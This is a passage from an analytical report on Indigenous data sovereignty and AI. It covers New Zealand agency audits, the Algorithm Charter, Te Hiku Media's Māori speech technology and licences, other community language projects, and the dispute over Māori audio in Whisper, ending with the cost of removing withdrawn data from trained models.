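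Some repositories can attach notices to a dataset describing Indigenous authority over it and how the community expects users to treat it. An auditor could start by counting these notices, which is easy, but they only inform users. A repository could label every file correctly and still let anyone download the data, so a high count would be little evidence that it follows CARE's principle of authority to control.

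### Thirty-nine agencies answer the same questions

Karaitiana Taiuru, a Māori specialist in data and AI ethics, sent the same questions to 31 government departments, six Crown agents, the police and the Independent Children's Monitor. He asked how each body defined Māori data, what policies it had, whether it had succeeded in applying them, how many staff worked on the subject and where it stored its data. He presented the results in a university seminar, *Developments, cultural appropriation/taxation with Māori in AI and Data Governance* (Taiuru, 2025).

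| Subject | Results for the 39 bodies |
|---|---|
| Definition of Māori data | 16 had none, 10 had written their own, 5 used Te Kāhui Raraunga's and 8 gave other answers |
| Staff time for Māori data | 28 had none, 9 had the equivalent of 47.5 full-time posts between them and 2 didn't answer |
| Data strategy or policy | 24 had one, 3 were developing one, 11 had none and 1 withheld the information |
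| Māori and Treaty rights in that strategy | 16 of the 24 recognised them and 8 did not |

The staffing figures are the most informative, because a policy needs somebody to carry it out. One agency accounted for 15 of the 47.5 posts. An agency with no posts may still have a records manager who does the work alongside other duties, but it has no staff time dedicated to it.

Taiuru counted three organisations that had taken up the Māori Data Governance Model in some way within about two years of its release. Two were trying to apply parts of it, though one of them considered it largely inapplicable to its area. The third, a government website, only cited it. Another 14 had their own frameworks reflecting Māori values. Taiuru thinks this approach, in which Māori and data experts fit the principles into an agency's existing rules, has produced the most successful efforts in government. Agencies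 that ignore the Model may therefore still be doing something useful, but they can change their own frameworks whenever they choose.

Official-information requests have an advantage over voluntary surveys because the law obliges agencies to answer unless they have grounds to refuse. The sample therefore isn't limited to agencies that are proud of their record, and only two failed to answer the staffing question. But officials are describing their own organisation and know that the reply may become public, so their replies are good evidence of whether a document exists but much weaker evidence of whether anyone follows it.

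Taiuru's breakdown of the frameworks adds up to all 24 bodies with a data strategy, but he counts eight of those bodies as not recognising Māori at all, so either the categories overlap or one count is wrong. He also reports that no local council has implemented Māori data sovereignty, but his list of bodies includes no councils, and he doesn't explain how he checked.

ARANZ's *A practical framework for implementing Māori AI and Data Governance and Sovereignty* (2026), a notice for a talk by Taiuru, also presents the findings more starkly than the seminar figures do. It states that most government entities lack a working definition of Māori data, but in the seminar figures 16 of 39 (41%) have none. The total passes half only after adding the three that point to Stats NZ (which has no set definition), the two that use an outdated document and the one that only tags items in its media library.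 The notice also promotes Taiuru's own framework, and he advises organisations on the subject for a living. He therefore has an interest in showing that the existing models have failed, though this doesn't make his counts wrong.

Taiuru also examined Māori organisations. Of 85 iwi with a web address ending in iwi.nz, 62 hosted both their email and their website overseas, and some of these hosted membership databases there too. Only six kept both email and website in New Zealand. Among the public bodies, three stored most of their data solely in New Zealand and 11 solely in Australia. Where data is stored doesn't determine who controls it, since an iwi could encrypt files held overseas and keep the keys, and a server in Auckland may belong to an American company. Still, judging by these figures, possession in the OCAP sense appears to be expensive and inconvenient even for the people who most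 want it.

Taiuru did not ask whether a Māori body can refuse anything, so the results measure how far agencies have prepared for Māori data governance, but not which of the five levels of say Māori have. An agency with a definition, a strategy and 15 staff may still make every decision itself, while an agency with none of these may have promised an iwi a veto over a particular dataset.

### The Algorithm Charter, five years on

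The Algorithm Charter, which dates from July 2020 and promises a Māori perspective, is the closest thing to a natural test of voluntary commitments. The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed the Charter's first year for data.govt.nz by interviewing 25 agencies and experts, surveying others and examining documents (*Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand Year 1 Review*, 2021). By then the Charter had 27 signatories.

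Support was almost universal, but practice lagged well behind. Agencies had mostly drawn up lists of their algorithms and rated the risks. Many didn't know what the promise of a Māori perspective required them to do in practice with an algorithm. Most knew they ought to consult but were unsure what to do next. They also reported that there were too few experts in Māori data and that everyone called on the same people.

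No agency thought that the Charter had stifled innovation, and most saw little burden in complying. Taylor Fry thought this was partly because few had yet done anything about specific algorithms. One agency that made sophisticated use of algorithms had declined to sign because it feared it couldn't afford to comply. The reviewers suspected that it had overestimated the work, but it had at least taken the promises seriously enough to consider the cost of keeping them.

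Another problem was that agencies rated the risk of their own algorithms. Some interviewees said this method was easy to game. When agencies compared case studies, some thought another agency had underrated the risk of a key algorithm.

The terms of Taylor Fry's review excluded the Charter's text, its voluntary status and its outcomes, which are among the most important questions. The Charter itself excludes Māori data sovereignty. The reviewers could therefore find out whether agencies liked the Charter and what they had done in response, but not whether Māori fared any better under the algorithms.

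The government responded to the review's 24 suggestions with a phased plan, according to data.govt.nz's *Charter implementation plan*. The Open Government Partnership, an international body that assesses governments' promises on openness, rated the commitment to strengthen the Charter as low in ambition, with moderate early results. Johniel Bocacao (johnielb) sorted the suggestions that called for action into seven groups. He judged two complete and two partly complete, and found no public evidence of progress on the other three. The main achievement was a toolkit for algorithm impact assessments, released in December 2023, which helps agencies work through a system's likely effects before using it.

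Two years later, no agency had published a completed assessment. In *Re-Engineering New Zealand Government Guidance for Trustworthy AI System Delivery*, Bocacao, Knott and Lensen blame the lack of enforcement. They consider the Charter world-class in principle. The toolkit supplied the detail the Charter lacked, but agencies did not have to use it. Bocacao reports that agencies with AI tools had carried out only privacy assessments, which can miss harm to a group.

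Bocacao also searched every signatory's website by keyword in December 2025 and found just one agency-wide list of algorithms, from the Ministry of Justice, though a keyword search may well miss some. Taylor Fry reported in 2021 that the police had put a list on their website, so either it was gone by 2025 or the search missed it. Either way, a member of the public would have had trouble finding it.

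Signing the Charter seems to have been a poor guide to whether an agency had changed its rules. Of the 20 signatories in Taiuru's study, nine had a data governance plan that recognised Māori, six had a plan that did not, and five had no plan. So 11 had promised to build a Māori perspective into their algorithms without recognising Māori in a plan for governing the data behind them.

### Companies and the people affected

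There is less evidence about companies. Taiuru quotes a 2025 survey by the AI Forum, a New Zealand industry body, in which 43 organisations said they included a Māori voice in designing or developing AI, and 113 said they did not. When asked how, respondents most often mentioned Māori employees or contractors (27 answers), followed by Māori organisations (19) and customers (16).

These forms of involvement differ widely. A Māori software engineer may improve a product considerably, but she works for the company and can't give consent on behalf of her iwi. Even the 19 answers about Māori organisations could describe anything from a single meeting to a signed agreement. The survey therefore gives a rough upper limit on how many of these organisations share decisions, and the true figure is probably far lower.

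Macquarie University's *Relational Futures* (2026), by Bronwyn Carlson and Tamika Worrell, draws on what Indigenous people in Australia said about AI in an online survey of 36 people and in yarning circles with 22 participants. Yarning circles are a form of group conversation that Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander peoples use. The researchers also used AI to create an "Elder" as a provocation for participants. In an article for ADM+S, a research centre on automated decision-making, they quote one participant who described AI as having "no accountability, no checks and balances, no responsibility".

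Carlson and Worrell present these as initial findings from a continuing project. They wanted a first qualitative baseline of Indigenous views on AI, and the study suits that purpose because it can show what people worry about and how they explain it in more detail than a tick-box form would. It can't show how common those worries are, because even a random sample of 36 would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points in either direction, and online surveys seldom get a random sample. An artificial Elder is a good way to start a conversation, but it may provoke stronger distrust than an ordinary chatbot would.

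Carlson and Worrell recommend formal decision-making roles for Indigenous people in AI governance, and community control and consent over data in all AI systems. Participants in their study found existing safeguards inadequate. The study doesn't measure what any hospital, police force or company does, so it isn't an Australian equivalent of Taiuru's figures.

### When a policy exists only on paper

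New Zealand's foreign ministry seems to do well on most of Taiuru's measures. Its 2024 strategy has a detailed definition of Māori data, six principles, a governance group and a four-phase roadmap from discovery to permanent practice. The strategy refers to co-governance and to Māori rights to decide what data the ministry collects and how it uses that data. But the roadmap has no dates, and the only outside member of the governance group the ministry mentions is an adviser from another government ministry, Te Puni Kōkiri, which is responsible for Māori development.

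In July 2026 a requester sent the ministry Taiuru's questions again and added new ones about AI. The ministry replied that its answers on definitions, policies, implementation and staffing had not changed since January 2025 (MFAT, 2026). It had already published a list of its AI systems and its privacy assessments. The requester also asked for any analysis of those systems under Te Tiriti, any record of talks with iwi about them, and any document showing whether they used Māori data. The ministry refused these parts of the request because the information did not exist.

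This example covers only one agency, and some of its AI tools may do nothing more sensitive than summarise meetings. But the ministry has no document on whether the tools use Māori data, so it has no written basis for saying that their use is limited in this way. The ministry would still have passed a survey that checked only for a Māori data strategy.

Government guidance has a similar weakness. When asked who had advised on the Māori and Treaty content of its AI guidance for regulators, the Ministry for Regulation (2026) replied that no specific Māori expertise had gone into writing or reviewing it. The ministry said it recognised the importance of Māori data sovereignty and had pointed readers to trusted sources. That is a defensible way to use scarce experts, provided that regulators follow the links and that the sources tell them what to do.

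Better audits would examine systems as well as policies. West describes an audit that did this for a single system, New Zealand's COVID contact-tracing app. Some of the experts Taylor Fry interviewed proposed regular, non-binding audits of Charter compliance, modelled on the checks of public record-keeping that agencies must undergo every five years.

An auditor with that mandate could pick a few AI systems at each agency and ask who approved them, whether any Māori body had the power to refuse them, and whether one had ever done so. British Columbia's joint data committee can already answer such questions about the requests it reviews, but most of the New Zealand agencies would first have to assign someone to find the answers.

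## AI systems built under Indigenous control

A few Indigenous organisations have built AI systems, and others have set the terms on which their staff may use a company's model. The Indigenous-built systems are small, and nearly all deal with language. Peoples with endangered languages have an urgent use for transcription and synthetic speech, and they often hold recordings that companies can't find elsewhere. The best-documented case is Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in Kaitāia, in the far north of New Zealand.

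### How Te Hiku Media gathered its recordings

Te Hiku dates from 1990 and is accountable to five iwi. For decades it has interviewed elders who grew up speaking Māori, mainly so that listeners could hear how they spoke. By 2022 it had about 1,600 archive recordings, many on old video and cassette tapes, and 3,500 hours of partly labelled audio, according to Mahelona's *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* (2022). To make this material easier to use, Te Hiku decided to build a speech recogniser.

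Speech recognition software is trained on recordings paired with the words the speaker said. In 2018 Te Hiku asked Māori speakers to record themselves reading sentences aloud. MIT Technology Review's *A new vision of artificial intelligence for the people* (2022) reports that about 2,500 people made some 200,000 recordings in ten days, or 310 hours of speech. The station told them that they would still own their audio and that it would act as guardian. Caleb Moses, a data scientist on the project, thought that only a Māori organisation could have done it. The collection later grew to 505 hours. By the time of Mahelona's talk, reviewers had checked 148 of those hours and rated 17% as poor for faults such as wrong pronunciation.

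Companies including Lionbridge, an American supplier of speech data, offered to pay for Māori recordings, but Te Hiku refused to sell. It could refuse because it held the files itself, which OCAP calls possession. But this protected only Te Hiku's own files, and OpenAI trained its Whisper speech recogniser partly on Māori audio from the web.

### Terms of the kaitiakitanga licence

Te Hiku shares each of its tools under a separate version of what it calls a kaitiakitanga licence. The most important version covers the Papa Reo API, which lets other developers' software process Māori speech.

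A developer can use Te Hiku's transcription tool only if Te Hiku judges that the developer's aims fit Māori customs and values. *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* (Kukutai, 2024) reports that the developer must also sign a legally binding agreement. The agreement rules out surveillance, tracking, mining Māori data, building collections of Māori text or speech, and anything else inconsistent with Māori data sovereignty principles. The ban on building collections matters most for AI because it stops a developer from using Te Hiku's transcripts to train a rival model.

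Under the *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License*, the radio station Te Hiku Media remains guardian of the service, and users remain guardians of the audio they submit. Another tribal radio station could therefore transcribe its archive without giving up control of the recordings, and decide whether Te Hiku may use them to improve the service.

The licence also explains why Te Hiku doesn't publish its tools openly. Many Māori and other Indigenous people lack the resources to benefit from public goods, so open release would mostly help those who already have engineers and computers. This is a reasonable objection to the idea that open data treats everyone alike. But the restrictions also prevent independent researchers from freely examining or building on the work.

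Rongo, Te Hiku's pronunciation app, has different terms. The app processes recordings on the user's phone, and Te Hiku receives nothing unless the user chooses to share. If the user shares a recording, Te Hiku Media becomes the guardian of it and of the scores the model gave it. The station may then use both for improving its models and for Māori-led research on pronunciation. The licence has no clause on withdrawing a recording.

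Te Hiku doesn't share its decisions with outsiders. Individual speakers can choose whether to contribute, but they don't vote on who gets a licence. Te Hiku calls the licence a "living license" and says it will change it as necessary. Speakers rely on the station's accountability to the five iwi for protection. As at Te Urewera, the organisation holds the power, and its members have to trust it or challenge it from within.

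Other groups have wanted to copy the licence. Taiuru proposed five more Māori data licences based on it. Te Hiku holds the copyright in the licence's text and requires approval for reuse. *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (Te Hiku Media, 2022) explains that Te Hiku's small team can't answer every enquiry and gives priority to Indigenous communities and their supporters.

### How to measure a speech recogniser

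Engineers usually judge speech recognition by word error rate. They compare the software's transcript with a correct one and count three kinds of mistake: wrong words (substitutions), missing words (deletions) and extra words (insertions). Then they divide by the number of words the person actually spoke:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ words spoken

Suppose a speaker says ten words, "the boat left the bay before the storm came in", and the software produces "the boat left bay before a storm came in now". It has dropped one "the", changed another to "a" and added "now". Three mistakes in ten words make a word error rate of 30%. A lower rate is better, and the rate can exceed 100% if the software adds enough extra words.

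The measure can mislead because it gives all mistakes equal weight. Writing "a" for "the" counts as much as getting a person's name wrong.

Te Hiku's first speech recogniser used software from the non-profit Mozilla and about 400 hours of recordings, and had a word error rate of 27%. Te Hiku later moved to a design from the chip maker NVIDIA and expanded the training data to about 5,000 hours, and the rate fell to 10% (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024, *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies*). Lee's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, an article on NVIDIA's website, gives the recogniser's accuracy as 92%, and as 82% for speech that mixes Māori and English. If accuracy there means 100% minus the word error rate, the 92% figure is equivalent to an error rate of about 8%.

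### The dialect error that held up a release

Te Hiku's language specialists and engineers control corrections to its recogniser. One version kept losing text when one speaker in an interview gave way to another. The language specialists put together an hour of radio news in which the speaker changed often, and the engineers used it to test a new model. They also joined clips of different people to create more training examples. The new model handled the changes better and had a lower overall word error rate.

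But the new model no longer recognised speech in the local dialect. Most Māori speakers pronounce "wh" roughly as "f", while many native speakers in the Far North pronounce it as "h". They say "hakarongo" for *whakarongo* (to listen), but the spelling stays the same. Earlier models had handled this pronunciation, but the new one turned *whakamua* (forward) into "haka mua", which makes no sense.

The specialists refused to approve the model. The team suspected that training on 930 extra hours of English had made it link the sound "h" too strongly with the letter. Engineers added about 90 hours of Māori speech from around the country and more than 500 hours of artificial speech that switched between the two languages. This fixed the problem and further lowered the word error rate. The same model had also begun to confuse *ko* and *kua*, two words that can open a sentence, but the specialists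 didn't withhold approval over this because either word was grammatical and the mistake was unlikely to upset anyone.

Leoni and colleagues describe a team of two or three language specialists and three or four engineers and data scientists. An engineer looking only at the score would have released a model that failed the elders whose speech Te Hiku most wanted to preserve. Te Hiku employs the people who correct the model, so it didn't need a framework or a statute to give it the right to make corrections.

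### A second Māori voice, from Waikato

Te Hiku also built a synthetic voice that reads Māori text aloud. Te Puni Kōkiri, the ministry for Māori development, helped pay for a version for people who speak through assistive devices. The voice has a distinctly northern accent, and *A new reo Maori AI Voice*, a University of Waikato project summary, asks what would happen if the iwi of Waikato or Maniapoto, further south, wanted their own.

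Te Taka Keegan, a professor, and his master's student Kingsley Eng built a Maori text-to-speech model, described in the IEEE Spectrum article *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026). They recorded Ngaringi Katipa, a translator and teacher who speaks the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect. She first read from books, which gave 4.5 hours of speech, and then from lists of sentences and rare words that Keegan's brother, a linguist, had supplied. After cleaning the recordings, they had 7 hours and 45 minutes of speech, while developers often recommend hundreds of hours.

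Two choices helped them manage with so little. They converted the text into a description of its sounds before training, so the model didn't have to learn Māori pronunciation from the spelling. Vowel length is important because it can change a word's meaning, as with *keke* (cake) and *kēkē* (armpit). They also tried three open-source designs and chose Piper, which gave the best results and can run offline on an ordinary computer.

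The synthetic voice had a word error rate of 6.78%. For synthetic speech, this normally measures how much a transcript of the audio differs from the text the software was given to read. It can't be compared with the 10% for Te Hiku's recogniser, which had to transcribe elders, interviews and public meetings. The researchers also asked 68 fluent speakers, including members of Katipa's family, to tell the synthetic voice from the human one. They were right 65% of the time, compared with about 50% expected from guessing.

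Control of the voice has not been settled. In September, 1News' *What is real?* (2025) reported Keegan's view that the speaker gives up her rights in the voice under New Zealand law. In May 2026, IEEE Spectrum reported that the voice belonged to her under ordinary intellectual property rules. Keegan has consistently said that, in the Māori view, the voice is a treasure from her ancestors and her community has a say over it. He wants guardianship to pass from the university to the three iwi Katipa belongs to, Waikato, Maniapoto and Raukawa, and he has held back public release while he talks to them.

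University of Waikato's *A voice for the future* (2025) reported that the AI voice was expected to be ready within a couple of months. Te Ao Māori News' *University of Waikato AI voice project backs Maori led sovereign AI* (2026) reported it was still in testing in February. By May it was ready, but the talks on guardianship were continuing. Keegan offers the project as a template for other iwi. They might avoid trouble by agreeing on guardianship before they record anyone.

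### A Hawaiian testing programme that uses company models

KĀʻEO, the Hawaiian-language school assessment programme, used two commercial models, rather than training its own, for a problem that few outsiders could help with. The programme writes its test questions only in Hawaiian. Its statisticians can see when pupils unexpectedly fail a question but can't read it, and the question writers aren't trained in the statistics. Very few people can do both jobs, and translating secure questions into English would break confidentiality rules.

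In October 2025 the team reviewed 58 questions with suspicious results (12 in language arts, 27 in mathematics and 19 in science). Google's NotebookLM, which answers from documents the user supplies, compared each question with its results, the programme's guidelines and better-performing questions. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet then turned the analysis into plain advice for the writers. The two tools helped produce six briefings, which described problems such as ambiguous wording.

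*Bridging Psychometric and Content Development Practices with AI* describes the controls on AI use. One reviewer checked the analysis against the statistics, and a member of the KĀʻEO team checked the language and culture. No advice reached the writers without the team's approval. Staff couldn't let the models alter Hawaiian text, and any use that affected live tests had to remain research until outside reviewers had verified it. NotebookLM deleted each session when it closed, but Anthropic kept Claude sessions for 30 days, so the paper describes a setup in which Claude had no direct access to the secure test material.

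The programme alone decided whether to use the models and whether to accept their advice. But it had no say over what Google and Anthropic had trained them on, and it can't correct them or stop a company from retiring them. The evidence that the advice helped is limited. The team judged success by whether reports were complete, accurate and acceptable to reviewers. It didn't test whether pupils did better on the revised questions, or compare the briefings with what a bilingual expert would have written.

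### Vavanagi and its scale of community involvement

Hula is a language of Papua New Guinea with about 10,000 speakers. Members of a WhatsApp group discussing the slow work of translating the Bible wondered if AI could speed it up. A technically minded member used AI coding tools to build Vavanagi, a website where people translate English sentences into Hula and can add voice recordings.

The group's administrators became the reviewers. *Vavanagi* (Olewale, Merx and Vylomova, 2026) reports that 77 translators and four reviewers had produced 12,124 sentence pairs by early 2026. Reviewers approved 91% of sentences at the first attempt. People in the cities, who tend to use Hula less but have more money, pay into a prize fund for translators in the villages, who earn 0.10 kina a sentence. At that rate, the whole collection would have cost about 1,200 kina. The technology has cost less than US$20.

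Olewale and colleagues also propose a scale for comparing such projects, because people use the term "community-based" loosely. A project's place on the scale depends on who started it, who designed it, who runs it from day to day and who controls the data.

| Level | What the community does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives its views, often before the launch |
| 2 | Supplies data or feedback to a project that outsiders plan and run |
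| 3 | Runs the daily work on a design from outside |
| 4 | Substantially reshapes a project that outsiders started |
| 5 | Starts, designs and runs the project, and controls the data |

They place Vavanagi at level 5 and six earlier projects at levels 2 to 4. The scale is useful because it separates doing the work from designing it. At level 3, for example, local people might record every sentence for a project whose aims they did not choose.

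The scale is an incomplete guide to power over AI because it doesn't cover who may train on the data, who may use the resulting model or who can withdraw it. A project can also reach a high level without giving everyone a vote. Vavanagi has one administrator, who imports the English sentences and exports the approved translations. Vavanagi's creators also rated the project themselves. The community hasn't yet trained a model, so the hardest decisions are still to come. It plans to build a translation model first and then a speech recogniser.

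### The Esethu licence and paid commercial use

Te Hiku refused to sell its recordings, but in South Africa the AI company Lelapa AI and its partners chose to charge some users for theirs. *The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025) describes a licence for ten hours of isiXhosa recordings, in which eight paid speakers read from a government magazine.

Anyone may use the recordings for research and other non-commercial purposes if they credit the source and share adaptations on the same terms. Commercial users need a separate agreement and must pay, but African businesses are exempt from the fee. A business counts as African if it is registered and based in an African country, or if its largest shareholding is African. All income must go towards making more recordings in isiXhosa or, if the partners agree, other African languages.

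The licence gives speakers paid work and could fund more of it, but it gives them little control. Lelapa AI and its partners remain stewards of the data and set the terms. No council of isiXhosa speakers can refuse a customer, and with millions of speakers it would be hard to decide who should sit on one. Free access depends on African rather than isiXhosa ownership, so a company in Cairo qualifies, while an isiXhosa speaker in London who sets up a business with mainly British investors does not.

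The income forecast is also doubtful. Rajab and colleagues project that reinvested fees could expand the collection from 10 hours to 893 within a year. They assume monthly income that starts at 1% of the cost of the original 10 hours and grows by 20% a quarter. At those rates, the first year's income would total about 16% of that cost, enough for less than two more hours at the same price.

### Who decided, and what came from outside

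| System | Who decided on training | Who decides on release | Who makes corrections | Main outside support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Te Hiku's recogniser | Te Hiku, using recordings it had permission to use | Te Hiku, through its licences | Its language specialists and engineers | NVIDIA chips and software; public funding |
| Waikato voice | Keegan and Eng, with the speaker's consent | Unsettled; talks with three iwi | The researchers, with a Māori language evaluator | A gift from Google; open-source software; donated hosting |
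| KĀʻEO | Google and Anthropic | The KĀʻEO team, for each piece of advice | Its reviewers can correct the advice but not the models | Both companies' models and servers |
| Vavanagi | No model yet | The Hula administrator, for the data | Four community reviewers | Google's Firebase database; AI coding tools |
| isiXhosa recordings | Lelapa AI and partners | The same partners, through the licence | The same partners | A base model from Meta; a public hosting site |

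All of these projects depend on outsiders, but some kinds of help are easier to lose than others. Keegan can keep using Piper whatever its developers do, because he has a copy that runs offline. If Google closed an account, KĀʻEO would lose its analysis tool at once, and the Hula community would have to rely on whatever copy of its data it had. Vavanagi's creators describe the community as governing its data. The community does make the rules, but the records are on Google's servers, so by OCAP's standard it has control without full possession.

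Funding creates a different kind of dependence. Keegan said that Google attached no conditions to its gift and claimed no ownership. The gift allowed him to pay Katipa fairly and employ Eng. But Catalyst IT, a New Zealand company, donated hosting for only one year, and the three iwi may take on the hosting costs along with the guardianship.

Te Hiku has had more durable support. According to Mahelona, a Treaty claim over 4G mobile spectrum funded its speech research. The government's Strategic Science Investment Fund later paid for work to evaluate its speech recogniser. The state that had suppressed the Māori language paid for some of the technology to restore it. Te Hiku trained its newer models on NVIDIA's A100 chips, which only a few organisations in New Zealand could afford. Most small language communities have no comparable Treaty claim to draw on for funding.

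### Did community control cost accuracy?

No one has built the same system both with and without community control, so the effect of that control is hard to isolate. The best evidence comes from *Fit for our purpose, not yours*, by Duncan, Leoni and colleagues, which compares Te Hiku's speech recogniser with OpenAI's Whisper and Meta's MMS. Te Hiku's model has 120 million parameters, compared with 1.55 billion for the large Whisper models and 1 billion for MMS. Te Hiku trained it on its own recordings because it would not use data collected without permission.

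The team created its own test, Te Taumata, from 37 speakers and about 89,000 words. The part it cares about most uses four native speakers born before 1930. The team's recogniser steadily improved on their speech but got slightly worse on younger first-language speakers and on mixed Māori and English. The team accepted this because the elders' speech was the priority, so the community itself chose where community control would reduce accuracy.

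The recogniser also got worse on FLEURS, a widely used test of speech in many languages. Duncan and colleagues argue that the test is at fault. Its Māori section consists of sentences translated from Wikipedia and read by only four people, two of whom pronounce Māori poorly. In one sentence, the translator used *taumaha*, a word for physical or emotional weight, to describe heavy traffic.

The case against FLEURS is good, but Te Taumata has weaknesses too. It leans towards the dialect of the far north and comes from Te Hiku's archive, so it favours a model built for that kind of speech. Te Hiku also keeps the test private to protect the community's sovereignty, so outside researchers can't use it to check Scoop's (2024) description of Te Hiku's tools as the best in the world. That description may be true for Far North Māori. Te Hiku could let an independent Māori linguist run the test without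 publishing the recordings.

The isiXhosa project handled its shortage of data in another way. Its developers took Meta's MMS, which already recognised the language, and trained it further on their own recordings. The best word error rate fell from 35.6% to 31.0%, which is encouraging for so little data, although the test used only 40 minutes of speech from two people. A community using this method can control the few hours of speech it adds, but it has to accept the thousands of hours that Meta had already used to train the model.

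The choice is harder for general language models. ChatGPT and Claude already write fluent standard Māori, which they learned from text and audio that companies took without permission, as *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* reports. Keegan would like each iwi to have its own language model, trained on its people's speech. An iwi that insisted on consent for every document would have far less data to train on than OpenAI or Anthropic. If it started from a company's model instead, it would gain the fluency but rely on data that its people never agreed to share. Careful work can largely make up for a small collection when building a synthetic voice or speech recogniser, but none of these projects has shown that it can do so for a chatbot.

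### Could the licences survive a court case?

No court appears to have ruled on either the kaitiakitanga licence or the Esethu licence. Te Hiku has the stronger position because its API customers sign a contract. If a customer used the service for surveillance, Te Hiku could sue for breach, and a judge would have little trouble interpreting the wording. The ban on anything inconsistent with Māori data sovereignty principles would be harder to enforce, because each side's experts could disagree about what those principles require.

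A contract binds only those who agree to it, so it wouldn't bind a company that copied Māori speech from YouTube without dealing with Te Hiku. New Zealand's privacy law wouldn't fill the gap, because it protects only individuals. Kukutai concludes that Māori communities themselves may be the best defence against misuse.

In practice, Te Hiku's main protection is that it still holds its recordings and runs the service. It can turn away a customer before any harm occurs, or cut one off without going to court. By contrast, anyone can download the isiXhosa recordings from a public website. If a foreign company trained a commercial product on them without paying, Lelapa AI and its partners would have to find out, prove it, and decide whether ten hours of speech justified the legal fees.

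## Technical tests of withdrawing data from a model and correcting it

Te Hiku Media's refusal to sell its recordings didn't keep Māori speech out of the training data for Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. OpenAI released Whisper in September 2022 after training it on 680,000 hours of online audio. *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023) reports that 1,381 of those hours were in te reo Māori, the Māori language. That is 0.2% of the total, but nearly three times the 505 hours in Te Hiku's volunteer collection.

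### The dispute over Whisper

The team behind Papa Reo, Te Hiku's language technology project, objected within months (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, *OpenAI’s Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*, 2023). Their main questions were where OpenAI had got its Indigenous data, who had given it access, and who had given it the right to make something new from that data and release the result as open source. The software developer Simon Willison reproduced them in a blog post of the same title (Willison, 2023). OpenAI did not respond when Chandran asked for comment.

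The most direct request for removal came on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. In *Māori language governance & removal*, a user called mmitchell proposed that the developers of OpenAI's Whisper work with Māori on how others may use Māori data, then retrain every version of the model without Māori-language data. Sanchit Gandhi of Hugging Face replied that OpenAI had scraped the Māori audio from the web, like the rest of the training audio. OpenAI had released the models but not the dataset, so nobody else could retrain them.

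Keoni Mahelona of Te Hiku then wrote that his side wanted to know what the data was, where it came from and how OpenAI had obtained it, and that they didn't want access to it. Gandhi had no details beyond those in OpenAI's paper on Whisper. Māori therefore didn't have even the lowest level of say, which is to be informed. A speaker can hardly withdraw a recording without knowing whether OpenAI has it.

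Retraining would not have recalled the copies either. A developer outside OpenAI has already made *Whisper Small Maori* by fine-tuning a smaller Whisper model on the Māori part of FLEURS, the test set that Te Hiku criticised for poor pronunciation. That developer could keep sharing the model whatever OpenAI did with the original.

The wider objection remains. In November 2026, the Māori technologist Amber Craig argued that Māori data should stay in Māori hands because its value leaves the community when technology companies get it (Hill, 2026, *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge*).

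### Lawful access without community consent

A developer can disclose its data sources, unlike Whisper's developer, and still bypass the community. *WorldSpeech* (Asonitis, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) lists the source and legal basis for each part of a public collection of 65,000 hours of speech in 76 languages. The collection includes 34 hours of Inuktitut, an Inuit language, from the Legislative Assembly of Nunavut in Arctic Canada. The researchers found no earlier public collection of Inuktitut speech with matching human transcripts.

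The stated legal basis for using the Inuktitut speeches is the assembly's terms of use and parliamentary privilege. For Māori speeches in New Zealand's Parliament, it is section 27 of the Copyright Act 1994, which puts parliamentary debates outside copyright. Neither basis requires the consent of an Inuit or Māori organisation. The members chose to speak in public, and some may well want software that can transcribe them, but agreeing to a public record of a debate doesn't imply consent to training speech models on it.

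Asonitis and colleagues did adapt to other owners' terms. They used Romansh recordings from a Swiss broadcaster under a data-sharing agreement. Radio Free Asia and Radio Free Europe have more restrictive terms, so for their recordings they publish only transcripts, time stamps and links, and users must get the audio from the source. The same arrangement would let an Inuit archive keep its audio and later take it offline, although the archive couldn't recover copies people had already downloaded.

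Whisper models matched the Inuktitut and Māori recordings to the official transcripts. A model that Māori had objected to therefore helped produce another Māori dataset, which would remain even if OpenAI withdrew Whisper.

Communities sometimes demand that others delete such datasets. *IKTRACE* mentions that the Algonquian Dictionaries Project, which covers a family of Indigenous languages in North America, demanded that improperly extracted data be deleted from AI repositories. But deleting a dataset does not change models already trained on it.

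### Retraining from scratch and sharded training

The surest way to remove data from a model is to build the model again without it:

1. Find every withdrawn record in the training data, including duplicates and transcripts.
2. Delete those records.
3. Discard the old model and start with fresh parameters.
4. Train on everything that remains.
5. Replace the old model wherever it is running.

A model retrained from scratch without the withdrawn records can't have learned anything from them. It may still learn the same things elsewhere, for example from an outsider's retelling of a story that a community has withdrawn. The main drawback is the amount of computation required. To remove the hours of Māori speech from Whisper this way, OpenAI would have to process the other 99.8% of the data again.

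*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) proposed sharded training to reduce the computation needed to remove data from a model. The developer splits the data into, say, 20 parts called shards, puts each record in only one of them, and trains a separate small model on each shard. The system combines the small models' answers, for instance by a vote. If someone withdraws a record, the developer retrains only the model that was trained on it, which takes about a twentieth of the work of retraining them all.

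Each small model learns from much less data, so the combined system may be less accurate than one large model. The developer also has to choose this design before training, so it doesn't help with a model like Whisper, which OpenAI trained as a single system.

### The cost when a whole community withdraws

Sharding saves much less when many people withdraw together. Suppose a developer spreads records at random over *S* shards, and a community withdraws *k* of them. Any one record misses a particular shard with probability 1 − 1/*S*, so all *k* records miss it with probability (1 − 1/*S*)^*k*. The average number of shards that the developer has to retrain is therefore:

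shards to retrain = *S* × (1 − (1 − 1/*S*)^*k*)

With 20 shards, the results are:

| Records withdrawn | Shards to retrain, on average | Share of a full retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 5% |
| 10 | 8.0 | 40% |
| 50 | 18.5 | 92% |
| 100 | 19.9 | 99% |

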